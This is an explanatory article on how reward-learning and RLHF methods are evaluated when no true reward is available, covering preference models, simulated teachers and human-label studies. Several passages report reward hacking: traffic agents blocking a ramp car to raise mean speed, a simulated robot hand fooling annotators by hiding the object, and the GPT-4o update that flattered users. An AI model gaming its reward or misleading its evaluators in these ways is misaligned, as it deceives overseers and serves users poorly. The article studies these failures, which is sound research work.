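# Evaluating reward-learning methods when no ground-truth reward function exists

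## Why a learned reward is hard to check

Reward learning is a set of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from indirect evidence, such as their choices between two options, their demonstrations of a task, or a rough written objective that needs correcting. It is part of reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high numerical score. The best-known variant is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the central method for fine-tuning large language models. Researchers also apply reward learning to robots, games and simulated control problems.

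### Rewards, policies and returns

Suppose a city wants a program to steer a few automated cars at the point where a ramp joins a highway. At each moment the program observes the positions and speeds of nearby cars and sets an acceleration. Its rule for choosing actions is the policy. One full run of the traffic is a trajectory, and a short piece of a run is a segment. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step of the agent's behaviour, and the sum of those numbers over a trajectory or segment is the return:

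R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less unless γ = 1. Traffic involves chance, so training aims at a high expected return J, the average return over the trajectories a policy produces.

The true reward is the one that expresses what people want. Travellers care about how long the journey takes, so the true reward for a traffic system might be the negative of the mean commute time. A proxy reward is one that stands in for the true reward. Mean speed is a natural proxy here because it also measures how smoothly traffic flows, and it seems equivalent at first. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on mean speed in a traffic simulator and found that the larger policy networks learned to stop the automated car on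 the ramp, so the cars on the highway never had to slow down to let it in.

If the proxy reward is mean speed, keeping a car from merging onto a highway can increase it. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, the nine might slow to 25 metres per second while it travels at 20, for a mean of 24.5. If it stays stopped on the ramp, the nine can hold 30, and the mean across all ten cars is 27. The proxy reward is higher, but the mean commute is also longer because the ramp car's passenger isn't moving. Behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward is called reward hacking.

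### Learning a reward from comparisons

An engineer who distrusts mean speed can ask people to judge the traffic directly. Casper and colleagues divide the usual procedure into three steps: collect human feedback, use it to train a neural network (the reward model) to predict human judgements, and train a policy on the model's rewards. The feedback is most often pairwise preferences, where a person watches two clips and picks the better one.

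To turn such choices into numbers, the method needs a human model, i.e., an assumed rule by which a person's reward produces their choices. The prevalent one, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

R(A) and R(B) are the returns of the two clips. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss:

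L = −Σ [(1 − y) log P(A preferred to B) + y log P(B preferred to A)]

The sum is over all labelled pairs, with y = 0 if the person chose A and y = 1 if they chose B.

Clip A shows the ramp car merging, and clip B shows it waiting while the highway flows freely. Early in training, the network might give A a return of 1 and B a return of 2. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is then 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. The person prefers A, so this pair adds −log 0.27, or about 1.31, to the loss. If training moves the returns to 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted chance rises to 0.73 and the pair adds only 0.31. Repeating these corrections over many pairs produces a reward function that nobody wrote by hand.

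The Bradley-Terry model predicts choices using only the difference between the two clips' returns, so adding ten points to both changes no prediction. If the difference is 1, the model predicts that people will choose the better clip 73% of the time, and if it is 2, 88% of the time. The model therefore assumes that how consistently people choose one clip over another measures how much better it is, which is a strong assumption about people.

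### Success, and why nobody can compute it

The purpose of a learned reward is to produce good behaviour, so the natural measure of success is policy regret, the true return lost by using the trained policy instead of the best one:

policy regret = J(best policy) − J(trained policy), both measured with the true reward

If the best possible policy gives a mean commute of 10 minutes and the trained policy gives 14, the regret is 4 minutes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) similarly classes a reward function as misspecified when its optimal policy earns less true return than the best possible policy. A learned reward can therefore differ from the true one and still count as a success. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise note that a good policy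 often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model.

Computing regret requires the true reward, both to find the best policy and to score both policies. An engineer who had the true reward could train the agent on it directly and would need no clips or preferences. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, observe that reward learning is useful precisely where nobody can specify the true reward by hand, and Casper and colleagues conclude that direct evaluation is impossible in most applications.

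Testing the reward model on comparisons held back from training takes little effort and is worth doing, but it only shows whether the model predicts people's choices between clips like those it was trained on. The agent, however, is trained to maximise the model's output, and Casper and colleagues note that this training tends to lead to behaviour unlike the labelled examples, where the model is least accurate.

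### Asking people again

Developers usually check a learned reward indirectly, by training a policy on it and asking people to judge what the policy does. This catches one important class of error, in which the reward network is wrong about behavior that its labels did not cover. For example, Casper and colleagues report that language models trained without a penalty for drifting from their starting point often learn to produce nonsensical text. Any reader would reject such text, so fresh labels expose the mistake.

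Collecting new approval ratings does much less to address mistakes in the judging itself. Casper and colleagues point out that failures in training and evaluation will be correlated because both rely on human approval. In a version of the ramp example, the judges see only a camera view of the highway. The true return is minus the commute in minutes, so merging gives −10 and blocking the ramp gives −14. The judges like the free-flowing traffic and cannot see the waiting car, so they in effect add 6 points to blocking the ramp, which raises it to −8. A policy trained on their approval therefore blocks the ramp. A second panel watching the same camera adds the same 6 points and judges the policy an improvement, so neither panel's scores include the 4 minutes of regret.

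Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged two-dimensional images of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, and the annotators could not tell this from a grasp. More annotators viewing the same images would not have helped, because averaging judgments reduces random disagreement but not an error that all the annotators share. Random disagreement is also considerable. In three language-model projects that Casper and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time.

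A commercial case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant, and users complained of flattery. OpenAI explained that the update had introduced a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company's offline evaluations missed the problem and some testers found the model slightly "off", but favourable results from trials with users persuaded the company to launch. Users' approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release, while the testers' concerns, which came from a different kind of judgement, proved more accurate.

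Indirect evaluation requires training a policy for every test, which is expensive and noisy. The outcome also depends on the choice of algorithm, the network design and the computing budget, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear which of these choices matter most.

### Four ways to end up on the ramp

When a trained policy does badly, its behaviour alone seldom shows why. If the city's new policy leaves the automated car on the ramp, for example, at least four faults could be responsible.

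The proxy reward may be wrong, as in the original example of mean speed, and learning from preferences does not automatically prevent this. Some methods start from a written reward and correct it, but if there are too few corrections, the original error remains. Others learn only the weights on a fixed list of features. If the list contains speed and acceleration but nothing about waiting, no choice of weights can represent commute time. Pan and colleagues distinguish proxies that weigh the right considerations wrongly, proxies that measure the wrong quantity, and proxies that cover too small an area, as when a city monitors speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

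The assumed model of how annotators choose may be wrong. Annotators might reject a driving clip because of one hard brake while merging, whereas the Bradley-Terry model assumes that they added up the rewards over the whole clip. The fitted reward would then rate merging as worse than the annotators consider it. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the Bradley-Terry model may not match reality, and they describe alternatives, including one that gives extra weight to critical moments.

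Casper and colleagues give an example in which the error reverses the ranking. Evaluators always see option A as worth 1. They see option B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merits and see it as worth 0. They therefore choose A 60% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices gives A the higher return, by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Yet B is worth 4 on average, even if it really is worth nothing in the cases where its merits are overlooked. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise, and it is impossible to tell from the choices alone which decision rule produced them.

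The data may be too scarce or too narrow. If every clip came from a quiet hour, when ramp cars merge without waiting, the data contain no examples of a car that waits, and the reward the network gives to waiting is arbitrary. Michaud and colleagues found a similar problem in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal square, which appeared in one of two corners. They trained the network on the true rewards, without human labels, which ruled out human error and a wrong human model as causes. The correct rule gives 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. By inspecting the network and testing it on hand-made scenes, they found that it had instead learned to output 1 when no goal is visible and 0 when one is. The two rules agree on the training data because an agent standing on the goal hides it. When the researchers removed the goal altogether, the network output a value close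 to 1, although the correct reward was 0.

Policies trained on this reward nevertheless did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a second grid with goals in both corners. A third grid, which was proposed but not built, contains an object that deletes every goal on contact. The learned reward would send the agent to that object, and the true return would be zero. Policy regret therefore depends on both the reward function and the environment, so low regret in one environment does not guarantee low regret in another.

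Finally, the policy optimiser, the algorithm that searches for a policy with a high return, may be too weak. It can fail to find a policy that merges even when the reward for merging is exactly right. Michaud and colleagues note that when a trained agent misses its goal, it is often unclear whether the reward or the optimiser caused the failure. Yu and colleagues similarly criticise scoring rewards by the policies they produce, since such scores also vary with the optimisation algorithm and with randomness in the environment.

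A bad reward can also look sound when optimisation is weak. In the traffic simulator of Pan and colleagues, smaller and larger networks were trained on the same faulty reward, based on mean speed. The smaller networks merged properly, and only the larger ones learned to stop on the ramp, with an abrupt change in behaviour. Testing the reward with a small network alone would have missed the fault. For the same reason, two reward-learning methods may rank differently under a weak optimiser than under a strong one.

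Separating these faults requires an experiment in which some of them cannot occur. Researchers can write the true reward themselves, hide it from the learner, and train a second agent on it directly to see what the optimiser achieves with a perfect target. They can also use a known rule to generate preference labels from the true reward, but this removes doubt about the human model only by assuming the model is correct. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the practical difficulties of collecting human feedback may explain why so many studies simulate it, and the practice continues. In one set of tests in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) generated preferences from a hidden reward with the Bradley-Terry model, which they acknowledge can be limiting, and compared the learned reward with the hidden one. Researchers have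 used seven main stand-ins for the missing ground truth: a reward hidden in a simulator, labels from crowd workers, a model of human choice, human rankings, a large reward model, benchmark labels, and experts' answers.

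## Simulated teachers with a hidden reward, compared with crowd labels

Studies of simulated control usually use the reward function that comes with the simulator for each task as a stand-in for the true reward. A researcher can hide this function from the learner and have a program, called a simulated teacher, use it to answer the learner's questions. The researcher then uses the same function to score the final result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which brought preference learning to modern deep networks, used this method. According to *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith et al., 2021), that study and several later ones used a simulated teacher that never made an error.

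### The test step by step

One common test task uses the walker, a two-legged figure in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated tasks. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write out the reward for making it walk, which amounts to:

reward per step = posture × (5 × speed + 1) / 6

Posture runs from 0 to 1 and measures how high and how upright the torso is. Speed is the forward velocity in metres per second, limited to between 0 and 1. A walker that stays tall and upright earns 0.17 per step when standing still, 0.58 at half a metre per second, and 1 at one metre per second.

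The agent has no access to this formula. It starts by moving more or less at random, and the experiment stores its behaviour in clips of, say, 50 steps. The program takes two clips and adds up the hidden rewards in each. If the walker advances at half a metre per second in clip A and stands still in clip B, the totals are 29.2 and 8.3, so the program records that A is better. A reward network learns from a batch of these labels by minimising the cross-entropy loss. The agent then trains on the network's output, and its new behaviour supplies clips for the next batch. This repeats until the label budget runs out.

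To score the result, the researchers run the policy and add up the hidden reward it earns. They also train a second agent directly on the hidden reward, with the same algorithm, and divide:

normalised return = return of the agent trained on the learned reward / return of the agent trained on the hidden reward

If an agent trained on the learned reward earns 720 under the hidden reward, and an agent trained directly on the hidden reward earns 900, the normalised return is 0.8. This is a little different from policy regret, because the first agent is compared with another trained agent, which may fall short of the best possible policy. The ratio can exceed 1 if the second agent trains badly. But both agents use the same optimiser, so a weak optimiser is less likely to make a good reward look bad.

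When the labels contain no errors, a low score probably means that there were too few clips, the clips were badly chosen or the reward network learned the wrong thing from them. The labels are also free, so researchers can repeat the experiment many times and compare several methods on an equal budget. However, the test needs a task with a known reward. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decomposition and Foresight* that unsolved real-world problems have no simulated teacher.

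### Teachers with built-in errors

Real annotators are inconsistent, and Lee and colleagues designed B-Pref, a benchmark, around simulated teachers that err in specified ways. Their teacher prefers clip A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β [V(B) − V(A)]))

where V is a weighted sum of the hidden rewards in a clip of H steps:

V = r_H + γ r_{H−1} + γ² r_{H−2} + …

When γ = 1, V is the ordinary return. If β = 1 as well, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The constant β sets how consistently the teacher picks the better clip. The teacher chooses at random when β = 0 and never errs when β is very large.

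Lee and colleagues start from the error-free teacher and change one thing at a time:

- Randomness (β = 1). The teacher often picks the worse clip if two returns are close. If they differ by 10, it does so less than once in 20,000 pairs.
- Short-sightedness (γ = 0.9). The discount here shrinks earlier rewards, so a reward seven steps before the end counts about half as much as one at the end. The teacher mostly judges how a clip finishes.
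- Mistakes. The teacher reverses 10% of its labels, whatever the clips contain, like a person who presses the wrong key.
- Skipped pairs. The teacher refuses to judge if neither clip reaches a minimum return.
- Ties. The teacher answers "equal" if the two returns are close, and the network then learns from a label halfway between the two choices.

The thresholds for skipping a pair and declaring a tie rise as the agent improves. If the agent averages 600 points over a 1,000-step run, a typical 50-step clip earns 30 points. The teacher then skips a pair if neither clip reaches 3 points, and declares a tie if the clips differ by less than 3.

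Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking tasks (the walker and a four-legged robot) and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is their updated version of the 2017 method. PEBBLE first lets the agent explore so that the early clips are varied, and it rescores all stored experience whenever the reward network changes. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, with large gains on the robot arm. Both algorithms did fairly well with the error-free teacher and with teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did poorly when the teacher gave wrong labels, whether through randomness or mistakes. Training the reward network on slightly softened labels, a common remedy, barely helped in a test on the walker.

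On the four-legged robot, the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties produced better results than the error-free one, possibly because the error-free teacher must name a winner even when two clips are nearly equal, and training then pushes the reward network to separate them. Asking about the pairs on which the reward network was least certain gave the best policies on this robot, although the tie-declaring teacher called more of those pairs equal. The number of clear-cut labels therefore does not reliably indicate how much a method learns from them.

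B-Pref's strength is that it keeps the hidden reward fixed while changing the labelling rule, so a drop in the score has a known cause. It introduces one of the four faults described earlier, an error in the human model. However, Lee and colleagues chose the error rates themselves, and they acknowledge that perhaps no single error matches how people behave. The scale of the reward also matters, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the task unchanged but makes a teacher with β = 1 much more consistent. B-Pref adjusts the thresholds for skipping and ties to each task's scale, but its random teacher uses β = 1 for every task.

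The error rate chosen for a simulated teacher can determine how good a method looks. On a task where a robot arm presses a button, Cao and colleagues trained an existing preference method with a teacher that reversed 10% of its labels, and the robot succeeded 16.0% of the time. With 15% reversed, it succeeded 2.3% of the time. Their own method, which adds a learned correction to a hand-written reward, succeeded 98.8% of the time with 10% reversed and 46.0% with 15%. A reader who saw only the 10% results would think their method had nearly solved the problem of wrong labels. More simulation can't show which error rate is closer to that of real annotators, so that has to be studied in people.

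### Fifty people for every pair

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared a simulated teacher with a crowd on the walker's standing, walking and running tasks. For each task, they trained one agent on the hidden reward, one on labels from an error-free program and one on labels from people. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps. They collected labels in ten rounds of 100 pairs, the first after 10,000 steps and the last after 190,000, for a total of 1,000 labelled pairs per learned reward.

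In the human condition, fifty people judged each pair after reading a description of the task. They could choose either clip, call the two equal or say they could not tell, and the majority answer became the label. To get enough usable labels, the researchers sent 200 pairs per round to the crowd, threw out any that the majority could not judge (27 at most) and drew 100 from the rest. They repeated the draw and the training ten times. In all, 2,033 people took part.

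Metcalf and colleagues also tested the first round alone. No agent had yet received any information about its task, so the clips were the same for every task and for both kinds of label. The researchers trained rewards on these labels and then trained the agents for another 20,000 steps. The normalised returns were as follows.

| Task | First round only: people | First round only: program | Up to the last round: people | Up to the last round: program | After the last round: people | After the last round: program |
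|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

People's labels were better at the start on all three tasks. Over the whole labelling period the two sources performed almost equally, and afterwards the program's labels were better on all three tasks, by 0.35 on standing, 0.11 on walking and 0.07 on running. The values are measured against an agent at the same point in training, which had itself learned little early on, so values near 1 in the first columns do not mean that the agents had mastered the tasks.

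Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early lead to ties. The first clips show mostly random movement, and two such clips hardly ever have exactly the same return, so the program always named a winner, while people often called the clips equal. This fits the result on the four-legged robot in B-Pref, where a teacher that declared ties did better than one that never did.

The late gap opened after labelling had stopped, when the learned reward was fixed from step 190,000 and the agents spent another 310,000 steps maximising it. On the standing task, the agent trained on the program's labels rose to 0.96, while the agent trained on people's labels stayed at about 0.6. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the crowd's reward generalised less well to behaviour close to the goal. Had the experiment ended with the last round of labels, it would have shown almost no difference. As with the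 larger networks in the traffic simulator, more optimisation exposed a difference between rewards that had looked equally good.

How often the two sources gave the same label predicted little about the difference in returns. In the first round, people's labels matched the program's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Running had the lowest match rate but also the smallest difference in returns. These rates overstate the disagreement, because the program never labels a pair as tied, so every tie from the crowd counts as a mismatch. Ties may also explain why crowd labels that differed from the program's on 25% to 42% of pairs could train better agents, while randomly reversing 15% of labels ruined an existing method on the button task. Labeling two useless clips as equal does much less harm than preferring the worse of two clearly different clips. However, the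 tasks and algorithms also differed.

Agreement among the annotators was not a much better guide. Metcalf and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, while the crowd's labels lost their advantage. They also trained on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement. This gave a normalised return of 0.56 on walking, against 0.87 for a random selection, and 0.55 against 0.66 on standing. On running it gave 1.08 against 1.01, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The pairs with the lowest agreement were worst on all three tasks, so agreement carries some information, but discarding the contested pairs also removes useful labels.

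### Marking people against the program's answers

Every score in the table comes from the hidden reward, which also produced the program's labels, so the comparison favours the program. People received a written description of each task and never saw the reward formula. If their idea of standing well differs from the formula, an agent that learned their idea perfectly could still score less than 1.

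In the walker's reward, as Cao and colleagues give it, three quarters of the posture score depends on torso height, with full marks at 1.2 metres. A walker that crouches steadily at 0.9 metres with its torso perfectly upright scores about 0.67 for posture. Many people would say it is standing. If the crowd's labels didn't distinguish a crouch from a full stretch, an agent could satisfy the crowd completely and still lose about a third of the posture score.

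The formula gives full marks for any speed above a metre per second, so it never penalises a walker for running. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that an agent trained on people's labels for walking ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once, and lost no reward for it. The hidden reward is also a proxy. The simulator's designers wrote it to get a figure moving, and the experiment uses it as the ground truth.

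The gap of 0.35 on standing therefore has at least two possible explanations. People may have made errors, or they may have wanted something slightly different. Metcalf and colleagues favour the first, arguing that people found it harder to guide the agent as it approached the goal. On walking, people's labels did match the program's less in the last two rounds. The data on standing suggest the second explanation. Over the course of training, people's labels matched the program's less on standing than on the other two tasks, yet by the eighth round the annotators largely agreed with each other on most standing pairs. People struggling with a hard judgement tend to disagree with each other, but here they mostly agreed and departed from the formula. They may have shared a different standard, or they may all have missed the same thing, for example if small differences in torso height are hard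 to see in a short video.

Showing the finished policies to new people and asking which one stands better would help to decide between these explanations. If they preferred the agent trained on the program's labels, the crowd's labels would have produced a worse policy even by human judgment. If they saw no difference, much of the 0.35 would come from the choice to score with the hidden reward. Metcalf and colleagues used only that score, so their figures show that the two kinds of label lead to different behaviour, but not how much worse the policy trained on the crowd's labels is.

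### Whether the winning method wins with people

Most researchers use a simulated teacher to find out which of two methods is better. Metcalf and colleagues used only one learning method, so their results don't show whether a ranking of methods made with a simulated teacher would hold with human teachers. Showing that would require at least two methods, each tested with both kinds of teacher.

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models and purely theoretical papers. Of the 45, 22 tested their methods on people other than their own authors, and only 41% of those 22 included non-experts.

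Muslimani and Taylor tested their method with both simulated and human teachers. Before anyone supplies a label, the method trains the reward network to give a random policy's behaviour the lowest possible reward. With simulated teachers, they added it to four existing methods on nine tasks. It significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 combinations and never significantly worsened it. They then recruited 16 people to label clips of two simple balancing tasks, with 40 or 48 comparisons per run. The new method beat PEBBLE on both tasks, in either final performance or performance throughout training. On one task, balancing a pole on a cart, it did about equally well with human and simulated teachers.

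Ratings gave a similar result. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method that learns from grades for single clips. Eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged hopping robot, or both. They chose how many grades to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. With 100 ratings per person, R4 averaged a return of 1,410 on the hopping robot, compared with 724 for an earlier rating method. R4 also did better on the arm, as it had with simulated ratings, and switching to human ratings reduced its performance only slightly. Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to label clips of a robot arm opening a window, with a limit of 400 comparisons. Their method learned faster than PEBBLE, as it had on other tasks with a simulated teacher.

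In all three studies, the method that did better in simulation also did better with human labels. Still, each study compared only two methods this way, and one was always the researchers' own. The researchers also guided the participants' labeling. Muslimani and Taylor told participants to prefer the clip in which the pole swings higher. Kharyal and colleagues explained that slow, controlled movements near the target deserve better grades. Cao and colleagues displayed each clip's hidden return above the video, as a reference for doubtful cases, and asked the volunteers to avoid ties. Such guidance is reasonable, since people need to know the task, but it brings the labels closer to the hidden reward and makes the simulated ranking more likely to hold.

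### Errors that depend on what a clip shows

The volunteers sometimes went against the returns, even though they could see them on the screen. Cao and colleagues illustrate a kind of comparison in which most labellers preferred the clip with the lower return, because a movement that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. They don't report how often such pairs came up. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, participants likewise often gave different grades to clips with similar returns.

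When researchers regard this as error, they call it feature-dependent noise, meaning that the chance of a label contradicting the hidden reward depends on visible features of the clips. None of the errors in B-Pref depends on such features. Its mistaken teacher reverses every label with the same probability, its random teacher's errors depend only on the difference in returns, and its short-sighted teacher's errors depend only on when the rewards occur.

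Whether labeling errors are random or concentrated in one kind of pair matters even if the overall error rate is the same. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 90% of the labels for each kind of pair are right, and the network can still learn the correct order from the majority. But suppose 120 of the pairs compare an effective but clumsy movement with a smooth but less effective one, and all 100 errors are among them. Then 83% of the labels for those pairs are wrong, and the network learns to reward smoothness over effectiveness.

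Kharyal and colleagues work out the same limit for their own method. R4 trains the network so that the predicted rank of a clip, R̂, comes close to the grade c that a person gave it. If the grades for a clip vary around an average μ, the expected squared error is

E[(R̂ − c)²] = (R̂ − μ)² + Var(c)

The network cannot affect the last term, so training pulls the predicted rank towards the average grade. Suppose a clumsy but effective clip deserves a 2, and a mediocre clip deserves a 1 and gets a 1 from everyone. If 30% of people give the clumsy clip a 0 and the rest give it a 2, its average is 1.4 and it still ranks above the mediocre clip. If 60% give it a 0, its average is 0.8 and it ranks below. Scattered disagreement therefore does R4 little harm, but a bias that most people share can reverse its ranking.

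Calling these labels noise assumes that the hidden reward is right. The volunteers may dislike clumsy movement, in which case their labels are accurate and the hidden reward is incomplete. They may also be judging how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour, instead of adding up rewards. Simulated teachers can't show which explanation is right, because their labels depart from the hidden reward only in ways that somebody programmed.

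When researchers rank methods, the simulated teacher works best as a first filter. A method that cannot learn a task from thousands of error-free labels is probably faulty, and researchers can find this out without human labelers. If one method beats another by a wide margin, and keeps its lead when the teacher makes several kinds of error, the three small studies give some reason to expect the same order with people, as long as their preferences largely match the hidden reward. A narrow lead deserves less confidence, since replacing the simulated teacher with a crowd changed the same method's score on standing by 0.35.

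Simulated teachers are even less reliable for predicting how well an agent will perform with human labels, or how many labels it will need. On the walker, the simulated teacher's results would have led to an underestimate of how useful people's labels were in the first round and an overestimate of the final standing score. Simulated teachers are least trustworthy for testing methods said to handle human error, because the result depends on which errors the researcher thought to include.

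## Testing what people compare when they state a preference

A simulated teacher compares clips by whatever rule its programmer chose, so finding out which rule people use requires human labels. Researchers must also know the reward behind those labels, because otherwise a surprising choice could come from an unexpected reward or from an unexpected way of judging. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) therefore taught people a reward and then checked which rule best predicted their choices.

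### Three quantities a person might compare

The Bradley-Terry formula needs one number for each clip. Most methods use the partial return, r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁, which is the clip's own return and ignores whatever happens after the clip ends. A person might instead care about where the clip leads. Let V(s) be the value of a situation s, meaning the average return from s onwards if the agent behaves as well as possible. Then

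change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

People might also judge the decisions themselves. Let Q(s, a) be the average return from taking action a in situation s and behaving as well as possible afterwards. Then

regret = Σ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

Each term is the return lost by taking an action instead of the best one available. A clip containing only best actions has a regret of 0. The regret preference model predicts that people favour the clip with less regret.

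Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination, and it starts five steps away, so V(start) = −5. In clip A it drives two steps towards the destination, which leaves three. In clip B it drives two steps the wrong way, which leaves seven.

| | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A (towards) | −2 | −2 − 3 + 5 = 0 | 0 |
| Clip B (away) | −2 | −2 − 7 + 5 = −4 | 4 |
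| Predicted chance that a person prefers A | 50% | 98% | 98% |

Partial return scores the clips equally, but few people would consider them equally good. The other two models make identical predictions here, as they always do when actions have deterministic outcomes, because the change in expected return is then the negative of the regret.

The regret model can make different predictions from the partial return and change in expected return models when luck is involved. In a lottery where a ticket takes away 1 point and has a one in a thousand chance of adding 100, buying a ticket loses 0.9 points on average. One clip shows a person buying a ticket that wins, and another shows a person walking past the shop. The winner's partial return and change in expected return are both 99, so both of those models predict that people will almost certainly prefer the winner's clip. The regret of buying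 the ticket is 0.9 whether or not it wins, so the regret model predicts that 71% of the time people will prefer the clip of the person walking past.

Partial return and regret rank two clips the same way if outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore avoided the dispute over which one people use by labelling full trajectories in their work on repairing reward functions.

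### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and either one ended the run. Each move lost 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some squares also held a coin that added 1 point or a roadblock that subtracted 1. The designers wanted bad driving to be easy to spot and the best route to be hard to work out, as in many real tasks.

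The participants were 143 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Their instructions gave the rewards in dollars and stated that the aim was to maximise the van's financial outcome. They then drove the van on practice maps, each teaching one or two rules, and finally on the map used in the experiment. Afterwards, they compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

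The researchers removed 58 people who did badly on a quiz about the rules and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 labels.

Everyone had learned the same reward, so the researchers could calculate each clip's partial return and regret without looking at anyone's choices. Teaching people the reward also makes it much less likely that they wanted something else, as people might have in the walker study by Metcalf and colleagues, where the reward was hidden.

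This design makes the experiment less realistic. Participants judged clips by somebody else's goals, and they had driven the van to its destination several times, so they knew how a three-move clip was likely to continue. A person watching an unfamiliar robot knows much less about what will happen next and may pay more attention to what is on the screen. Calculating regret also requires knowing the best route from every square, which a computer could find on this small grid but cannot find in most real tasks. Because the researchers removed 65% of the participants, the results apply better to careful labellers than to typical ones.

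### How well each model did

Knox and colleagues measured the average cross-entropy loss of each model on labels held back from fitting. Guessing at random gives a loss of 0.693. The partial return model had a loss of 0.620, and the regret model had a loss of 0.573.

They also fitted a more flexible model, which could give any weight to the value of the start, the partial return and the value of the end. Its loss was 0.548. If that is taken as the best achievable loss, the regret model achieved about 83% of the possible improvement over guessing, and the partial return model about half. The fitted weights were −0.53 for the start, 1 for the partial return and 0.94 for the end, compared with −1, 1 and 1 under the regret model and 0, 1 and 0 under the partial return model. So people gave the value of a clip's end almost as much weight as the regret model assumes, and the value of its start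 about half as much.

Even the flexible model predicted individual choices only a little better than chance, so much of the variation could come from carelessness, differences between people and systematic biases. The gap between regret and partial return also depends on the choice of clips. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagreed. This distinguishes the models better, but a random selection of pairs might have shown a smaller gap.

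The researchers also learned a reward under each model, computed the best policy for it, and scored that policy with the reward they had taught. On their scale, a policy that moves at random scores 0, the best possible policy scores 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's policies usually scored slightly higher. With 18 to 91 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often.

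When the researchers used only their first 1,437 labels, the policy learned under partial return scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random, while the policy learned under regret scored 0.999. Human inconsistency can't explain this failure, since both models learned from the same labels. Partial return performed much better after the researchers collected labels for additional pairs, including some in which one clip reached the end of the task early.

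### What unlimited labels could reveal

The failure occurs because partial-return labels lack necessary information. Knox and colleagues call a model of human preferences identifiable if unlimited labels from that model, covering every possible pair of clips, are enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the true reward.

The regret model is provably identifiable. Clips made up entirely of best actions have zero regret and all other clips have more, so the zero-regret clips are preferred to the others. The labels therefore show which actions are best in every situation. Any reward function that reproduces all the labels must make the same actions best, so it must also have the same best policies. The proof holds even if the labels contain no randomness.

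Partial return fails in at least three cases:

- The task can end at different times. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but it can change what the agent should do. If the van's reward per step rises from −1 to +1, it should avoid its destination and keep driving forever.
- The labels contain no randomness. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 points or winning some larger or smaller prize, and declining it gives 0. People who compare partial returns always rank winning above declining and declining above losing. They do so whether the prize is 9 points, which makes the gamble a bad idea, or 11, which makes it a good one. If labels are random in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the frequency of each choice reveals the size of the prize.
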